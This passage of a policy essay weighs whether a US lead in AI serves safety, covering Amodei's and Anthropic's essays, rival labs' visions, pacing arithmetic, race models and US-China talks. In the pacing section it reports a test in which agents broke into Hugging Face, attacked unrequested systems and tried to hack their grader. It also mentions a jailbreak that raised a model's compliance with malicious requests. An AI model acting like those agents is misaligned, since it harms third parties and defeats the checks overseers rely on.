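By January 2026 Amodei was also warning about what the coalition's own members might do. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he ranks the actors he fears most. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, because China combines strong AI, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies with advanced AI come second, ahead of other undemocratic countries with large data centres and of AI companies, including his own. A government that wants to repress its people has always needed many officials, police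 and soldiers to carry out its orders, and some of them refuse, but with powerful AI a few people might be enough.

His rule is that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He finds fully autonomous weapons harder to judge, because a country like Ukraine may need them to defend itself, and asks for oversight so that a handful of people cannot command a drone army alone. The Decoder reported that critics responded by pointing to Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon and its partnership with Palantir, whose software helps the American immigration agency track migrants. Applying the rule requires someone to decide whether a given use makes a democracy more like an autocracy, and neither a defence contractor nor its customer is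 neutral on that question.

Amodei also gives two reasons not to settle for a balance of power between democracies and autocracies. If each generation of AI designs the next, the leader's advantage may become permanent, so Amodei wants to make sure that no autocracy gains that advantage. Even a stable balance would leave every bloc free to repress its own population, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

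In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described the coalition as more like a club with entry rules. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment, defend one another and deny supplies to adversaries. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards at home. For the United States, he suggested banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and ending government purchases of bulk personal data. He also wanted anyone facing government action to have a right to AI as capable as the government's. Democracies would join first, then other countries that met the standards, and ideally the whole world.

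In the 2024 essay, Amodei asked countries to support the promotion of democracy. In the 2026 version, he asks them to keep their own use of AI within limits, which an undemocratic government could in theory do. He also drops the call to scale quickly. He now wants independent testers to examine the most powerful models and the government to have the power to block dangerous ones, so the law would take over much of the responsible leader's role.

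### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Between those two essays, on 14 May 2026, the company published its most detailed account of the lead it wants. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes a competition between the United States and China on four fronts:

1. **Intelligence:** which countries develop the most capable models.
2. **Domestic adoption:** which countries make the best use of AI in business and government.
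3. **Global distribution:** whose chips and models the rest of the world runs on.
4. **Resilience:** which countries stay politically stable while AI changes their economies.

Anthropic considers intelligence the most important front but not sufficient, because China could have slightly weaker models and still come out ahead if it deployed them faster at home and sold cheap AI abroad. Anthropic says little more about resilience in the paper.

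In the first scenario, the United States closes the loopholes in its export controls, stops Chinese labs from distilling American models and promotes American AI abroad. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. When an American lab makes a leap like Mythos Preview in April 2026, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Chinese firms compete for customers only in a small group of autocracies. The lead attracts allies, who enlarge the market for American AI and help write the rules. This stronger coalition extends the lead.

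In the second scenario, Washington leaves the loopholes open or loosens the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, and China adopts AI faster than America does. Its military hackers get further into other countries' infrastructure. Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries because they are cheap. These data centres run on older Chinese chips, which China can spare for export because it uses American chips at home.

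In this bad scenario, the gap between models is about the same as today's, roughly half a year. Anthropic therefore treats a lead of that size as a losing position in 2028, partly because AI is advancing faster and each month will count for more. The paper's short announcement goes further and describes Chinese firms "even overtaking America", which does not happen in the scenario itself.

Anthropic estimates that tighter rules could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months, but it does not work out how large a lead would be enough. It reasons that more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and that AI will increasingly run those experiments itself. It cites one analysis in which Huawei produces 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The low end of Anthropic's range is close to the 13 months that the Institute for Progress attributed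 to the difference in compute alone. A 24-month lead would require a wider gap in chips or faster acceleration in America than in China.

Anthropic also claims that talks with China about AI safety have the best prospects when America has a large lead, partly because Beijing would want things that only Washington could give. Its paper reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of last year. It also reports that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when a common trick for getting around safeguards was used, compared with 8 percent for American models. These findings are a reason to want talks, but they do not show that a lead would make talks succeed.

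The history of nuclear arms control gives mixed evidence on whether a lead makes agreement easier. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union refused. The first agreement to limit the two countries' long-range missiles came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. But they had already agreed to stop testing weapons above ground in 1963, when the United States still had many more warheads. A follower may sign a treaty that reduces a danger to both sides, such as fallout from tests, but it has little reason to sign one that keeps it permanently behind. Trying to get a lead may also make agreement harder. Jeffrey Ding argues in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter, that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation. Losing that cooperation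 would be especially harmful if chips could one day be used to check that both sides were keeping an agreement.

### Is this a decisive advantage?

In the paper, Anthropic warns against the word "race" because it wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has won. The company expects the contest to go on indefinitely. It does not avoid such language entirely, since it also describes "a race for compute" and ends by hoping that democracies "are winning in 2028". Still, the warning suggests that Anthropic does not have a single conclusive victory in mind.

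Anthropic also asks for less than a decisive advantage, which would let America impose terms that China could not resist. It wants democracies to get "favorable terms" from authoritarian states, deter aggression and have leverage over Beijing on trade and AI governance. A government can do all of this even if its opponent can still refuse its demands.

Anthropic believes that AI will help to build its successors, that an advantage in chips therefore compounds, and that an army can deploy a new AI capability within weeks. Amodei adds in the January essay that AI might defeat nuclear deterrence, for example by finding submarines. These are nearly all the premises of the usual argument that a lead in AI becomes decisive. If they are true, a growing two-year lead would probably become decisive whether or not anyone had planned it, and the paper does not mention a point at which America should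 stop widening it. If adoption is slow instead, as it was with electricity, a two-year lead is worth much less than Anthropic thinks.

In the June essay, Amodei writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, a three-year lead is a 512-fold difference, compared with 8- to 64-fold for Anthropic's target. But if the doubling time fell to two months, an 18-month lead would produce the same difference. Anthropic's target could therefore be a modest lead or an enormous one, depending on how fast AI is improving.

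The entente of 2024 is a clearer case. It ends with adversaries giving up the competition because they are isolated and face a stronger military. This fits the looser meaning of decisive advantage but not Bostrom's, because the coalition would share the benefits and might hold its position only temporarily.

### What the other labs hope for

OpenAI's 2018 charter is about humanity as a whole and does not single out any country. The company promises to use its influence over AGI for everyone's benefit and to avoid uses that unduly concentrate power. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It also makes an unusual promise to stop competing and help if another project that shares its values and takes safety seriously comes close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be that project having a better-than-even chance of success within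 two years. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival qualified, so the promise does not bind it until it accepts that another project is both ahead and trustworthy.

In July 2024 Altman argued for a democratic lead in the Washington Post. He wrote that the only alternative to AI led by the United States and its allies, which would spread the benefits, was an authoritarian version. In May 2025 OpenAI began offering foreign governments help with building data centres, in coordination with Washington, and called this "democratic AI". A month later, Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity* described a different goal. Once researchers can make superintelligence do what people want, he wrote, it should be made cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. OpenAI could meet the first two conditions by selling access to everyone, but the third is hard to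 reconcile with a lasting American lead, because a company that only sells access can also withdraw it.

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, has put more weight on international institutions. In interviews in 2025 he called for a joint research centre for the last steps towards AGI, modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. He also wanted a monitor like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and something like a technical United Nations to help decide how to use the systems. If a shared centre took the last steps, it would matter less which company or country had been ahead until then. But in February 2025, when Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons, Hassabis also co-wrote a post arguing that democracies should lead in AI development.

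Zuckerberg wants AI to give individuals power. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter from July 2025, he described an AI that knows each user well and helps them pursue their own goals. He contrasted it with a central superintelligence that automates all valuable work while people live on a share of its output. A year earlier he had argued for an American lead based on openness. He thought closed models would not keep the technology from China, because spies could steal them, and that a world with only closed models would leave a few big companies and America's adversaries in control of the best AI. But in the 2025 letter he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly.

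xAI's stated aim is to understand the universe. Musk has argued that an AI that cares above all about truth would want humanity to survive, because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without them. Safety would then come from the AI's own curiosity, without any need for a careful company or a coalition of states. It isn't clear that this would be enough, since scientists are also curious about laboratory mice.

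Each of these pictures gives a large role to the company that offers it. They differ mainly in whom the public would have to trust. For Amodei it is a coalition of governments, with legal limits on what they and the companies may do, and for Hassabis it is international institutions. Zuckerberg's picture depends on millions of users getting along with very powerful assistants, and Musk's depends on the character of the AI. OpenAI's statements support both American leadership and a world in which no country has too much power, two aims that are somewhat at odds.

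### Would anyone control the winning system?

Tegmark attacked the entente in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), soon after Amodei proposed it. He distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either one finishes. He considers the race to AGI a suicide race because he believes companies are closer to building AGI than to controlling it. He argues that if the West races, China will too, both will cut corners on safety, and the winning system will obey neither government.

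Tegmark points out that most safety training teaches a model not to say harmful things, which may leave its goals unchanged, and that the leading companies spend much less on control than on capability. His alternative is "tool AI", which he defines as controllable AI that helps with specific goals. A company would have to show that its system met safety standards before releasing it. Jet engines, for example, must have less than a 0.0001 percent chance of failing per hour of flight, and AGI would need a similar numerical guarantee. He expects the United States and China to adopt such standards separately, out of self-interest, and then to press other countries to follow.

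A reader of the essay replied that much depends on which is more likely, losing control of AI or permanent authoritarian rule. A government can use AI to make its rule permanent only if it controls the AI. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that people can control AGI, and that if they can, a Chinese victory leads to permanent authoritarian rule nine times out of ten. A Chinese victory then brings a 9 percent chance of permanent authoritarian rule and a 90 percent chance of losing control, so it hardly matters who wins. If the chance of control is instead 95 percent, those figures become about 86 and 5 percent, and the winner matters a great deal. People who agree about China can therefore disagree about racing because they disagree about how likely control is.

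Amodei rejects the claim that AI will inevitably seek power, which he thinks rests on an abstract argument about incentives, but he accepts that losing control is a real risk. He thinks stopping is impossible because authoritarian countries would continue if the democracies stopped, and nobody could enforce an agreement. He would use chip controls to slow the autocracies and give democracies some time to be careful. His September 2026 call to pace frontier AI development went further and narrowed the disagreement.

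Tegmark's objection applies even if controlling AI is possible. If hurrying lowered the chance of control from, say, 95 to 70 percent, a country would be accepting a much greater risk of disaster in exchange for its lead. He proposes building only tool AI, which he defines as AI that people can control, but this leaves open how anyone would tell which systems qualify. His proposal also depends on Beijing coming to share his view of the danger, or at least wanting similar rules for its own reasons.

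### A false choice between two scenarios?

In his ChinAI newsletter, about two weeks after Anthropic's paper appeared, Ding listed seven assumptions that he considers unfounded. The fourth is that there are only two scenarios, a democratic one under American leadership and an authoritarian one. Ding also worries about AI surveillance, but he thinks it is a big leap from China keeping pace in AI to repression becoming entrenched around the world. American officials once expected the internet to spread democracy, but it did not liberate China, Russia or Iran. Ding suspects Anthropic of making the same mistake in reverse by assuming that Chinese technology will make other countries more authoritarian.

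He also doubts that the world will divide into an American and a Chinese system. Perplexity, an American AI search company, lets its subscribers use Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and it used to offer a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to remove censorship. If American companies can take a Chinese model and change its political answers, a model's country of origin is a weaker guide to the values it spreads. Such changes work much better with open weights than with a model that a Chinese company runs on its own servers.

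Ding did not describe the alternatives, but some follow from Anthropic's own four fronts. If either country could win each front, there would be 16 possible outcomes. For example, America might have the best models while China supplied most of the developing world, or Chinese models might catch up while Chinese businesses struggled to use them. Ding thinks the latter is quite likely, because Chinese businesses use cloud computing at only half the American rate. Anthropic's second scenario is nearly the opposite, with China adopting AI faster than America.

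In Anthropic's defence, it presents the scenarios as hypothetical illustrations of what policy could change, and it acknowledges that China could lose on intelligence and still win on adoption. Two contrasting cases are also easier for a legislator to use than 16. But Anthropic also uses the scenarios to argue for tighter controls. That argument depends on the first scenario being both better and achievable, and the company never compares either scenario with a world in which the two countries were close but had agreed on limits.

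The paper's urgency comes from its timeline, which Ding also doubts. He recalls that in January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all people in 2026 or 2027, and that the date is now 2028. If AI takes a decade or more to change the balance of power, the drawbacks of export controls matter more, because China would have time to build its own chip industry. One of Ding's readers objected that he gives only one sentence to the possibility that AI improves itself very quickly. The objection is fair, since Anthropic's argument relies heavily on that possibility, but the delayed forecast is still a reason to ask how the policy would work if AI took longer than expected.

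### Who counts as a democracy

Anthropic's *2028* paper uses "democracies" and "America and its allies" interchangeably. In its good scenario, all the frontier labs are American. Voters in France or India would have no say over those companies, and their governments would depend on Washington for access. When Anthropic stopped offering Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 on Washington's orders, people in other democracies lost access along with everyone else.

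The line between members and outsiders is also unclear. The first partner in OpenAI's programme for spreading democratic AI was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies. There is a case for including such countries, since they might otherwise buy from Huawei, and the rules of Amodei's coalition allow members that are not naturally aligned. But if a monarchy can join by promising to use AI responsibly, the coalition is defined by its standards of conduct and its ties to America rather than by democracy. It would then need someone to inspect its members.

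The same inspector would have to examine the United States. Amodei acknowledges in the January essay that safeguards against abuse are already eroding in some democracies, which he does not name. His coalition would refuse or expel a country that used AI to repress its people, but it could not expel the United States, the member with most of the chips and all of the leading labs, without ending the coalition.

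## Whether a lead buys time to slow down

A country that is ahead in AI can slow down for a while without being overtaken. This is the most direct link between leading and safety, and Amodei relied on it in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He uses "pacing" to mean deliberately slowing the frontier so that safety work can keep up. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would check that they had.

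Amodei gave two reasons for wanting this now. First, AI had been speeding up the development of the next AI since about the summer, and he feared the process could become too fast for people to control. Second, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The agents attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei worried that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

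Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with legal help from governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with China. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

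Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. He concluded that a key part of pacing is to keep the lead "as large as possible", in a sentence Qian quotes in ChinaTalk.

### The arithmetic of slowing down

Suppose a leader is *L* months ahead and slows to a fraction *f* of its normal speed, while its rival moves at *v* times the leader's normal speed. The gap then closes by *v* − *f* months every month, and the rival catches up after *L*/(*v* − *f*) months. If *v* is no greater than *f*, the rival never catches up.

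| Lead in months | Leader's speed | Rival's speed | Months until the rival draws level | Extra time gained, in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 12 | 6 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20 | 10 |
| 12 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 40 | 20 |

The last column matters most for safety. It shows how much later the leader reaches a dangerous level of capability than it would at full speed. A leader that spends 12 months at half speed makes six months of progress, so it gains six months. Against a rival at full speed, the time gained always equals the lead, however gently the leader slows. The rival reaches each level *L* months after the leader would have at full speed, so the leader can be at most *L* months late without losing first place.

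If China's progress doesn't depend on America's, a full stop of one or two years therefore needs a lead of the same length, and so does the extra year or two that Amodei wants. Anthropic's target of a 12-to-24-month lead matches this. Today's lead of about half a year would allow a stop or delay of only about half a year. But if the rival slows to 80% of its normal speed when the leader halves its own, a lead of just over seven months is enough to gain a year.

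### Whether China would slow down too

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs would be 13 to 14 months behind American ones, instead of six or seven, if they could not follow them closely. Following lets them distil American models, wait until specialised training data gets cheap, or copy a technique that an American lab has already shown to work. An American slowdown would gradually leave them with less to copy.

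ChinaTalk compares two ways of slowing down. A government could cap the computing power that labs use for research, or limit how much of that research AI automates, which would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. Or labs could test each finished model for longer before releasing it. If they took an extra six months, Chinese labs would have to wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, so the gap might not shrink. ChinaTalk does not count this as pacing, because the labs' own capabilities would keep growing at the same rate. It would give testers more time with each model but do little about a dangerous model that a lab uses only internally.

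The benefit of blocking distillation is also easy to count twice. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If that holds, Chinese labs will fall further behind even without a slowdown, but they will also depend less on American outputs, so a later slowdown will hold them back less. ChinaTalk doubts the defences will hold completely. Resellers still offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and distillers can still see a coding model's actions even when its reasoning is hidden.

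Parrack (2026) is more optimistic in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an essay published by Forethought. He thinks America's main advantage is its compute, which he puts at nine times China's, rather than its few months' lead in research. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. He estimates that this makes the American lab only about 1.9 times as fast when both have equally good models, because labs can't speed up research simply by running more experiments at once. A lab with that advantage could spend much of its compute on safety and still keep pace.

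Parrack's estimate makes *v* about 0.53, so a leader six months ahead could run at half speed for 19 years. Past data give some reason to doubt this estimate. If American labs had been 1.9 times as fast since 2023, the gap would have grown by about 17 months in three years, but Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months over that period. Copying may have hidden part of the advantage, and AI may only now be good enough at research for extra chips to matter this much. Parrack also makes an argument that doesn't depend on the estimate. American labs are not on track to protect their models from a foreign government's spies, so a rival could wipe out the lead overnight, and pacing would give the labs time to improve their security.

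Washington is also slowing China directly. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to foreign data centres that rent more than a small cluster to Chinese firms. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that such rentals provide about a fifth of China's compute, and a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models. If the Commerce Department enforces the rule, which ChinaTalk considers uncertain, six more months of lead would provide at least six more months in which to slow down. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a person familiar with Moonshot who said the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its foreign computing power.

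### How large a lead is enough

The arithmetic shows how long a lead would let a government slow down, but the government still has to decide when to do so. The people in Washington who could not tell Qian how large a lead is enough still wanted America to tighten export controls and stop distillation first, so that it would feel more comfortable about pacing. She concludes that they want a larger lead. If no lead is defined as enough, a government can postpone a slowdown indefinitely because it wants to get ahead first.

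Some ways of getting ahead also make it harder to slow down. Holding China back with chip controls is compatible with pacing, but Qian notes that supporters also want to push American AI forward, including through recursive self-improvement, which Amodei wants to slow. Amodei acknowledged part of the problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), writing that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices but "being ahead also accelerates the field".

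Qian thinks the demand for an ever larger lead comes from fear that China has some hidden advantage. She examines six possible advantages, starting with three inputs to AI development.

- **Talent.** Some well-known researchers have returned to China, including Moonshot's Yang Zhilin. But of every 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Chinese labs pay about an eighth as much and have fewer chips for experiments. These figures leave out researchers who never went abroad, and DeepSeek's success suggests that China can train good ones at home.
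- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it. Cheap power makes it easier to run inefficient chips, but it can't replace the advanced ones China lacks.
- **Data.** Only about 1.1 percent of web content is in Chinese, and apps such as WeChat keep theirs closed, so labs in both countries begin with much the same, mostly Western, text. The later stages of training need specialised data, and Qian considers China's industry for producing it far behind.

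These points support her view that none of the three would let China leap ahead during a slowdown of a year or so. Electricity could matter more in a longer slowdown, if China learned to make enough chips to use it.

Qian argues that the other three candidates (selling AI products, winning users for open-weight models and spreading AI through the economy) have little effect on who has the most capable models. Pacing would also leave American companies free to sell the models they already have. But if those models improved more slowly, cheaper Chinese ones would look better by comparison, and some customers would switch. That would be a real setback for anyone who, like Anthropic, treats global distribution as a separate front. ChinaTalk expects only part of the revenue American labs lost to go to Chinese labs.

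One possible reply to Qian is that governments could agree in advance on how large a lead is enough. If researchers needed an extra year, the threshold would be 12 months against an independent rival and about seven against one that slowed to 0.8. Officials could measure the lead on an index such as Epoch AI's, with a fixed rule for deciding when a follower has caught up. Supporters of a larger lead would then at least have to explain why the threshold should change.

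However, the index would miss models that labs don't release, and a politician who feared China could always demand a bigger margin. If AI progress sped up, there would be a good argument for doing so, because each month of lead would cover more capability. Setting a number would make Qian's indefinite postponement harder to hide, but could not prevent it.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose basing the threshold on danger instead. Governments would specify in advance when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, and would encourage any company that reached that point to move resources from its riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI. Fist and colleagues also want a longer lead over China, and they are not sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. Under their threshold, a country couldn't postpone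 action just because it wanted a longer lead, which avoids the problem Qian describes. The country would still need to know its lead, since that determines how long it can slow down.

### What a close race does to safety

Anthropic also argues that a close race weakens safety because it leads companies to cut corners. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this idea mathematically. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of ability and chooses a level of precaution, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest ability minus precaution builds the AI. The probability that the AI works equals that team's level of precaution. If it doesn't work, there is a disaster for everyone.

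Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity, which ranges from 0 (the team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Suppose every team knows the others' ability, the leader is 0.3 ahead of the second team, and enmity is 1. If the leader sets its precautions at 0.8, the second team can win by cutting its own to just under 0.5. That gives it a nearly even chance of success, whereas losing is worth nothing to it. The leader knows this, so it cuts its precautions to 0.3. The second team could then win only by taking no precautions, which would make disaster certain, so it gives up. This leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. In general, the leader's precautions equal its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

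The number of teams and what they know also change the risk. The table applies the paper's formulas to a race with enmity 1, where differences in ability can be up to twice as large as the advantage a team gains by dropping every precaution.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
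| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make a race more dangerous, because the second-placed team is likely to be closer to the first. But more teams make it safer when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters much more than haste. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. If differences in ability can be ten times as large as the advantage from haste, the risk is 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five.

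Knowing how close rivals are usually raises the risk, because a team that knows it is just behind has more reason to cut corners to get ahead. A public index of the gap between labs might therefore do harm. But Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy makes it harder to build trust, and rivals who wanted to slow down together would need some way to see each other's progress.

The model supports Anthropic's claim, but the nearest rival matters most. For Anthropic that is OpenAI, which would be just as close if every Chinese lab were two years behind. In an invented example, an American rival is 0.1 behind with an enmity of 0.2, and a Chinese rival is 0.5 behind with an enmity of 1. Either rival alone would lower the leader's safety level to 0.5. Widening the lead over the Chinese lab to 0.8 would not raise that level, because the American lab would still be 0.1 behind. On this reasoning,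 an agreement among American companies, Amodei's second step, would at first do more for safety than tighter chip controls.

Halving the follower's enmity also improves safety as much as doubling the lead. Only the follower's enmity matters, because the follower decides whether to gamble. The more Beijing fears an American victory, the larger the lead America needs to keep the race equally safe. A policy that lengthened the lead by 50 percent but also raised Beijing's enmity by 50 percent would not make the race any safer.

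The model assumes a single finish line and that every precaution slows a lab down. Parrack points out that precautions can also save time, because failures have already led to pauses of weeks or months and a cancelled release at OpenAI. The model is therefore better at showing whether each factor raises or lowers the danger than at predicting how large the danger is.

### Whether widening the lead makes joint slowing harder

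In the May 2026 preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues model when two states would each choose to pause the development of superintelligence if they cannot agree to slow down together. In the model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. The states' choices depend mainly on the gap between them, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how bad they think losing control would be.

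The model has four possible outcomes. If both states fear a catastrophe enough, both pause. If they are nearly level and fear losing the race more than a catastrophe, both race. In the third, both would prefer a joint pause but neither trusts the other to keep it. In the fourth, the leader pauses and the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake. Two of the paper's seven authors have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but they acknowledge that conditions that favour a pause currently seem limited.

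The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* places Amodei's essay in the fourth case, since he wants the leader to slow down and expects China not to. It argues that the follower stops when its fear of a catastrophe grows, and that cutting its chip supply does not increase that fear. This criticism is only partly fair to Amodei, because the gap also matters in the model, and a follower too far behind has little hope of overtaking. But chip controls do not make Beijing more afraid of losing control of AI, and they may increase its fear of losing the race.

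American leaders have also raised the stakes of winning. Trump rejected calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari reported in *AI slow down* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, nothing else would matter. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the larger the winner's advantage, the less room there is for a joint pause. A government that believed these statements, whether in Washington or Beijing, would have little reason to accept second place.

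The Chinese reaction to the essay was hostile. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called it an attempt to curb China's AI development, protect an American monopoly and "exclude China from the global AI governance system", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The essay appeared in a month when Beijing was already rejecting American accusations of distillation. The charge of exclusion leaves out Amodei's third step, which includes talks with China at four levels, from a joint ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause. But he wants those talks while the United States is "holding the line on export controls", as he put it in November, so Beijing may see them as a request that China agree to stay behind.

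Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. China might negotiate, or it might steal models, spend more on chips or threaten data centres. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said in remarks reported in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. If he is right, a longer lead could make Beijing more willing to talk.

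So far the two governments have kept talking despite chip controls, but only about modest subjects. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested in May that discussing chip exports in separate meetings might create a better atmosphere, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. A limit on the speed of development would be harder to separate from chips, because China would want to know whether it could ever catch up under the limit.

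### How far the US-China dialogue has got

In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation followed. Xi and Trump agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI. Bessent said the two countries would work on a protocol, particularly to keep the most powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups.

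After Xi's visit to Washington in September, both governments announced regular talks and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical. China's State Council called the talks the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, while the White House called them the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump dislikes the term AI and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology. The U.S. said the next exchange would take place by November, and China said it would take place in November.

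The incident channel still needs rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share. One likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows at present.

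In November Bessent said work on the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, Russia's state news agency. It is unclear from public reports whether the round planned for that month took place. Five days after Sputnik's report, Washington issued its rule on rented chips. By December 2026 neither government had announced any limit on the pace of development.

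Checking such a limit would be much harder than setting up a hotline. Amodei's model for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement is SALT, the talks that led to the 1972 missile agreement. But satellites could count missiles, as The New Indian Express notes, and the 1963 test ban left out underground explosions because nobody could reliably detect them from a distance. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

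## The Chinese picture: cheap, open AI as a public good

While Amodei and his critics disagree about who should be ahead in AI and by how much, the Chinese labs talk more about who gets to use it. When Liang Wenfeng started DeepSeek in 2023, he said he hoped that even a small app could use large models cheaply, and that a few people and companies would not monopolise the technology. Other Chinese labs use similar language but mean different things by it.

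### What Liang Wenfeng has said since 2023

Yu Lili (2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, asked Liang how DeepSeek would make money. He said it could publish most of its results and still find something to sell, and that larger companies would probably tie their models to their own platforms. But he gave curiosity as his main motive and said basic research made no commercial sense. The venture capitalists he had met wanted products soon, so his hedge fund paid instead.

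ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates a second interview with Liang, from July 2024. DeepSeek had just set off a price war in China by selling its V2 model for 1 yuan per million tokens, about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Liang said he had not expected the price war. He said DeepSeek neither subsidised its prices nor took exorbitant profits, and that AI should be affordable to everyone. He also defended openness on practical grounds, arguing that secrecy protects a company only for a while, since rivals were catching up with OpenAI anyway. He thought a good team was better protection, and said engineers like to see others build on their work. Asked whether DeepSeek would eventually close its models, as OpenAI had done, Liang said it would not.

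By 2026 Liang had outside shareholders to consider. According to Sinocism (2026), DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in its first external round. Liang put in 20 billion himself, Tencent 10 billion and the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund 1 billion. On 20 May he spoke to investors online for almost four hours, and a transcript leaked in July.

The transcript is unofficial, and neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it. Huxiu's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), which published the Chinese text, warns that it was transcribed by software, tidied up by AI and does not identify the speakers. However, in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, Li and Wen (2026) report that an institutional investor in DeepSeek vouched for the contents to them. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* adds that Liang was reportedly so angry about the leak that he paused a new funding round,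 which would be surprising if the transcript were fake.

Individual words in the transcript are less reliable. In the English translation by The Low Down, a newsletter about Asian technology, Liang is fairly sure that DeepSeek can reach the "office" level in coding but less sure about "MIS", which the translator identifies in a note as DeepSeek's own training software. These are probably transcription software errors for Opus and Mythos, two Anthropic models.

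Liang told the investors that DeepSeek's first few dozen employees had joined out of goodwill towards the world, not to get rich. He also presented goodwill as a good strategy. He thought that AI might one day make up a tenth of the economy and that history would abandon anyone who tried to keep all of that for themselves. He called his approach restraint and believed it made DeepSeek more likely to reach AGI. He said the one thing he could not give up was a stable team, which openness helps maintain because researchers want other people to see their work. He promised to publish even the strongest model, since he saw no benefit in keeping it closed.

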